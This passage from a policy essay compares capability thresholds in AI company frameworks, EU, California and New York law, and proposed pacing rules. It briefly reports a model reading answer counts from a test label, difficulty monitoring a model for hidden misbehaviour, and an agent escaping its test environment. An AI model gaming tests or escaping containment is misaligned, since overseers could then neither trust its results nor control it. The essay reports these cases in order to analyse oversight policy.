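The companies reply that the early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic defined its first levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly blank. It found the thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected once models approached them. Its main example was biology, where tests could no longer show that a model was safe but could not show that it was dangerous either. OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, well before any of its models came near the abilities the framework described.

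This reply makes a convincing case for revision. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests after discovering that some versions of its model had inferred how many answers were correct from a label left in the test software, which shows how tentative the numbers can be. Holding a company permanently to a pass mark on a test like that would not make anyone safer.

The reply is less convincing about timing and about who decides. A company can admit that a threshold was a poor guess, still apply it to the current model, and change it for the next one. OpenAI largely did this with Astra, which it rated under the existing definition of Critical after announcing that a revision was coming. Its lenient reading of "halt" was more doubtful, and an outside reviewer could have ruled on that without designing a better threshold.

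The companies have sometimes used their discretion to be more cautious than their rules required. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold that would have required this. Mowshowitz predicts that a lab will act as if a model has crossed a threshold when the model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to capture. He thinks both companies' release decisions so far seem good, given what they knew.

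None of these decisions set either company back very much. The pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and both companies stayed among the leaders. A company would find it much harder to judge its own model objectively if reaching a threshold meant halting for a year while a rival caught up, and neither company has yet faced that situation.

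## Thresholds in law and in proposals for shared rules

A company can't rewrite a legal threshold shortly before a model reaches it, as it can with its own. But lawmakers need a threshold that outsiders can check, for models that nobody has built yet, at companies that hold nearly all the evidence. The European Union, California and New York all set their thresholds in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

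### Counting operations

Training compute suits lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training starts. A lab plans a large training run months ahead and reserves the chips. It can't run a hacking test until it has a model, and the score depends on the software set up around the model and on how hard the testers try. Computing power also leaves records outside the lab, such as bills for chips and electricity.

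For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

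6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of California's, which is 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size. The same model would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The model would be weaker, but probably by less than the tenfold drop in computing suggests.

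### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute to the group. Developers of models in the group must test them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

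Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which they define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must cover four risks: weapons such as pathogens, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU therefore uses compute to decide which developers have to do this work, but the work itself concerns what their models can do.

California's SB 53 has a similar structure. It defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the same figure and required developers to report such models to the federal government until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with yearly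 revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties |
| Central duty | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
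| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

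- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This bar is far lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. The definition also has an odd gap. The second condition would not apply if a criminal gang directed a model step by step while it shut down a city's hospitals, because people would be overseeing the attack. Supervision makes no difference to the first condition, which would apply if the gang used the model to make a pathogen.

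SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set their capability thresholds and to follow the frameworks they set out. It doesn't set a threshold itself or require anyone to stop. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore addresses companies that quietly ignore their own rules, but it doesn't prevent a company from openly loosening a rule just before it would apply.

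New York's legislature came closer to a stopping rule in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law dropped the ban and largely copied California's approach.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to overturn state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a presidential order, set up a group of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court. But an order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not done so. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled.

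### A proxy that gets weaker

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If a lab became three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and one month. California's threshold would then no longer cover models as capable as those that just cross it now, and the EU's would only just cover them. American export controls on "high-performance computers" went wrong in the same way in the 1990s as chips improved, but now methods are improving too.

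A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. At the same time, it can miss a small, efficient model with dangerous skills, so legislators can't fix both problems by raising or lowering the threshold.

Neither threshold counts the computing done when a model is used, which is a separate problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token. If thousands of copies worked together on an attack and wrote a trillion tokens in total, they would use about 8 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of what the training took. Computing during use can also have a large effect on ability. Raising the reasoning effort more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, with no change in its training.

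California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have put heavier duties on developers. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers should have to check their models for danger, though a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. If SB 53's threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer writes some unnecessary documents. If crossing the threshold triggered a ban, the same mistake would do far more harm. The threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, since few of them could pay for 10^26 operations.

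Both laws allow for the figure to go out of date. The Commission can change the EU's number without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. California's revenue test may need revising sooner, because a new lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world and still escape SB 53's main duties.

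### The White House accord and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

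1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

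None of the four layers depends on a model reaching a particular level of capability. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

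The third and fourth layers would partly answer the complaint that companies judge themselves. But an auditor needs a standard for deciding whether a control "works", and without a shared threshold, that standard will usually be the company's own framework. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

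The same day, Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term. Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law.

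The existing federal definition of artificial intelligence sets no level of ability. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines it as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, which includes a spam filter. If officials simply replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a spam filter will count as super intelligence, and the phrase will no longer distinguish AI far beyond the best humans. A future law to limit "super intelligence" would then have to specify which kind it covers.

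### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei argues that federal law should go much further than the accord. His November essay proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. California's law has most of its effect at release, so these rules would apply earlier, when a model could already be stolen or misbehave inside the company. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

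The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei proposes a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning routine uses of AI in research. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait considerably.

This avoids the hardest part of setting a threshold, which is deciding how capable a model must be to automate research. It only requires showing that a model is significantly better than the last one. But a company could keep each improvement too small to count. A lab that improved its model by 5% every two weeks would have one almost 90% better after six months. The law would have to require comparing each model with the newest one that had finished its wait, using an agreed measure.

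Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, so the lab in the example would gain nothing by taking small steps. The model behind these estimates has needed repeated correction, but they suggest that the speed limit would delay these capabilities by months rather than years.

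Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. He also says, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The second is important for a rule based on thresholds, since a company whose model falls just below a threshold would otherwise have little reason to take extra care.

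### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei's essay appeared. They call for AI companies to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

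*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more able themselves. Perplexity would be the common measure of progress, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. The post does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or any penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

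Whether people can still monitor a model is a sensible condition. Given OpenAI's own trouble monitoring Astra, a strict reader could argue that the first threshold has already been reached. The proposal would have force if OpenAI stated what share of hidden misbehaviour a monitor must catch and agreed to stop if the monitor caught less.

The phrase "relative to people" is harder to make workable. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models from 2020 predict the next token better than people do, so perplexity has no useful human level. If human ability includes what people can do with AI tools, every better model makes people more able and raises the limit on the next one.

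OpenAI's leaders have held a similar position for years. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that an international authority should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing. They also warned against applying such standards to technology "far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*), but didn't say where the bar was. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, which anyone would need before setting such a bar.

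Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared because careful companies otherwise fall behind. They give the example of OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. A shared limit would remove that disadvantage, but only if every company believed the others were keeping to it.

### Limiting the work instead of the model

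A third approach limits how much computing power a company may use to make its models more capable, regardless of what those models can do. To enforce the limit, a regulator has to know which work counts toward it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a definition and three tests for it. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should persist even if companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

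Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. Westover and Sheffield still prefer to leave some work out, including narrowly defined safety research and product development. Companies could then move their chips to safety work, and outsiders would keep their access to the models. In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research. They also ignore activities that use very little computing power.

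*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), an AI Futures Project plan, describes how a company might apply a definition like this. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures in the company's SB 53 framework at first, and later somewhere with stronger penalties for misreporting.

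In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. In a second summary of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

The gain is limited because the cap is a percentage and the company keeps buying chips. Going from 64% to 15% initially cuts capabilities computing to less than a quarter of its previous level. But if the company's total computing doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one after a little over a year. An absolute cap would limit capabilities computing for longer, though companies would resist it more.

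The definition is so broad that it could hurt safety work. Dean and Larsen count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would be exempt, but research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully might not be, since it also makes the model more useful. Companies would then have a reason to favour safety research that doesn't improve capabilities, even when other research would do more for safety.

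Still, a cap on capabilities activities covers a case that a threshold for a single model misses. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models. Under a cap, moving a training run from one model to another would not have changed the amount counted toward the limit. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

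| Proposal | What sets it off | What the company must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | A model significantly more capable than before | Wait 60–90 days before using it to improve other models | A qualified agency |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Successive levels relative to people, with no figures | Show sufficient safeguards before going further | Nobody named |
| Cap on capabilities activities | A share of computing power, such as 15% | Move the rest to customers or safety research | An outside auditor |

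In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period keeps the newest models out of research for as long as the rule lasts. They also describe a freeze, under which no model above a chosen capability level may do AI research. This is an ordinary capability threshold, with the usual difficulty of deciding when a model has reached it.

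### Too weak, too early or too convenient

The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they fall far short. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Larsen and Dean likewise say that the year gained by their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and should be used to arrange something more durable.

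Amodei rejects a pause, but he too wants cooperation with China, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than an agreement on thresholds, but it would give each side some practice in reporting its failures to the other, which any agreement would need.

Other critics think the proposals come too early. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. As a result, its supporters promise benefits that may never appear, and its opponents attack plans nobody has made. He thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development could resume later from a worse position. Yet he expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. This is a reason to draft a better version now, even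 for people who hope it will never be used.

People have long suspected large companies of wanting rules that protect them, and Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. SB 53 is a poor example of such a rule, since its revenue test puts the main duties on the largest firms. A cap on the percentage of its chips that a company can use for capabilities research is a better one. Suppose the leading company has a million chips and uses 30% of them for this research, while a challenger has 300,000 and uses 90%. They are nearly level, at 300,000 chips against 270,000. Under a 15% cap, the leader could use 150,000 and the challenger only 45,000. The challenger could no longer make up for its size by concentrating on research, so the cap would preserve the leader's advantage.

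Exempting smaller companies would solve this, but it would also let them keep developing the same dangerous abilities at full speed. A cap on the absolute amount of computing used for capabilities would treat the two companies in the example more equally. It would also restrict the leader more, so whether a large company supports it is a fair test of that company's motives.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump, who has dismissed such calls, could veto it, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house.
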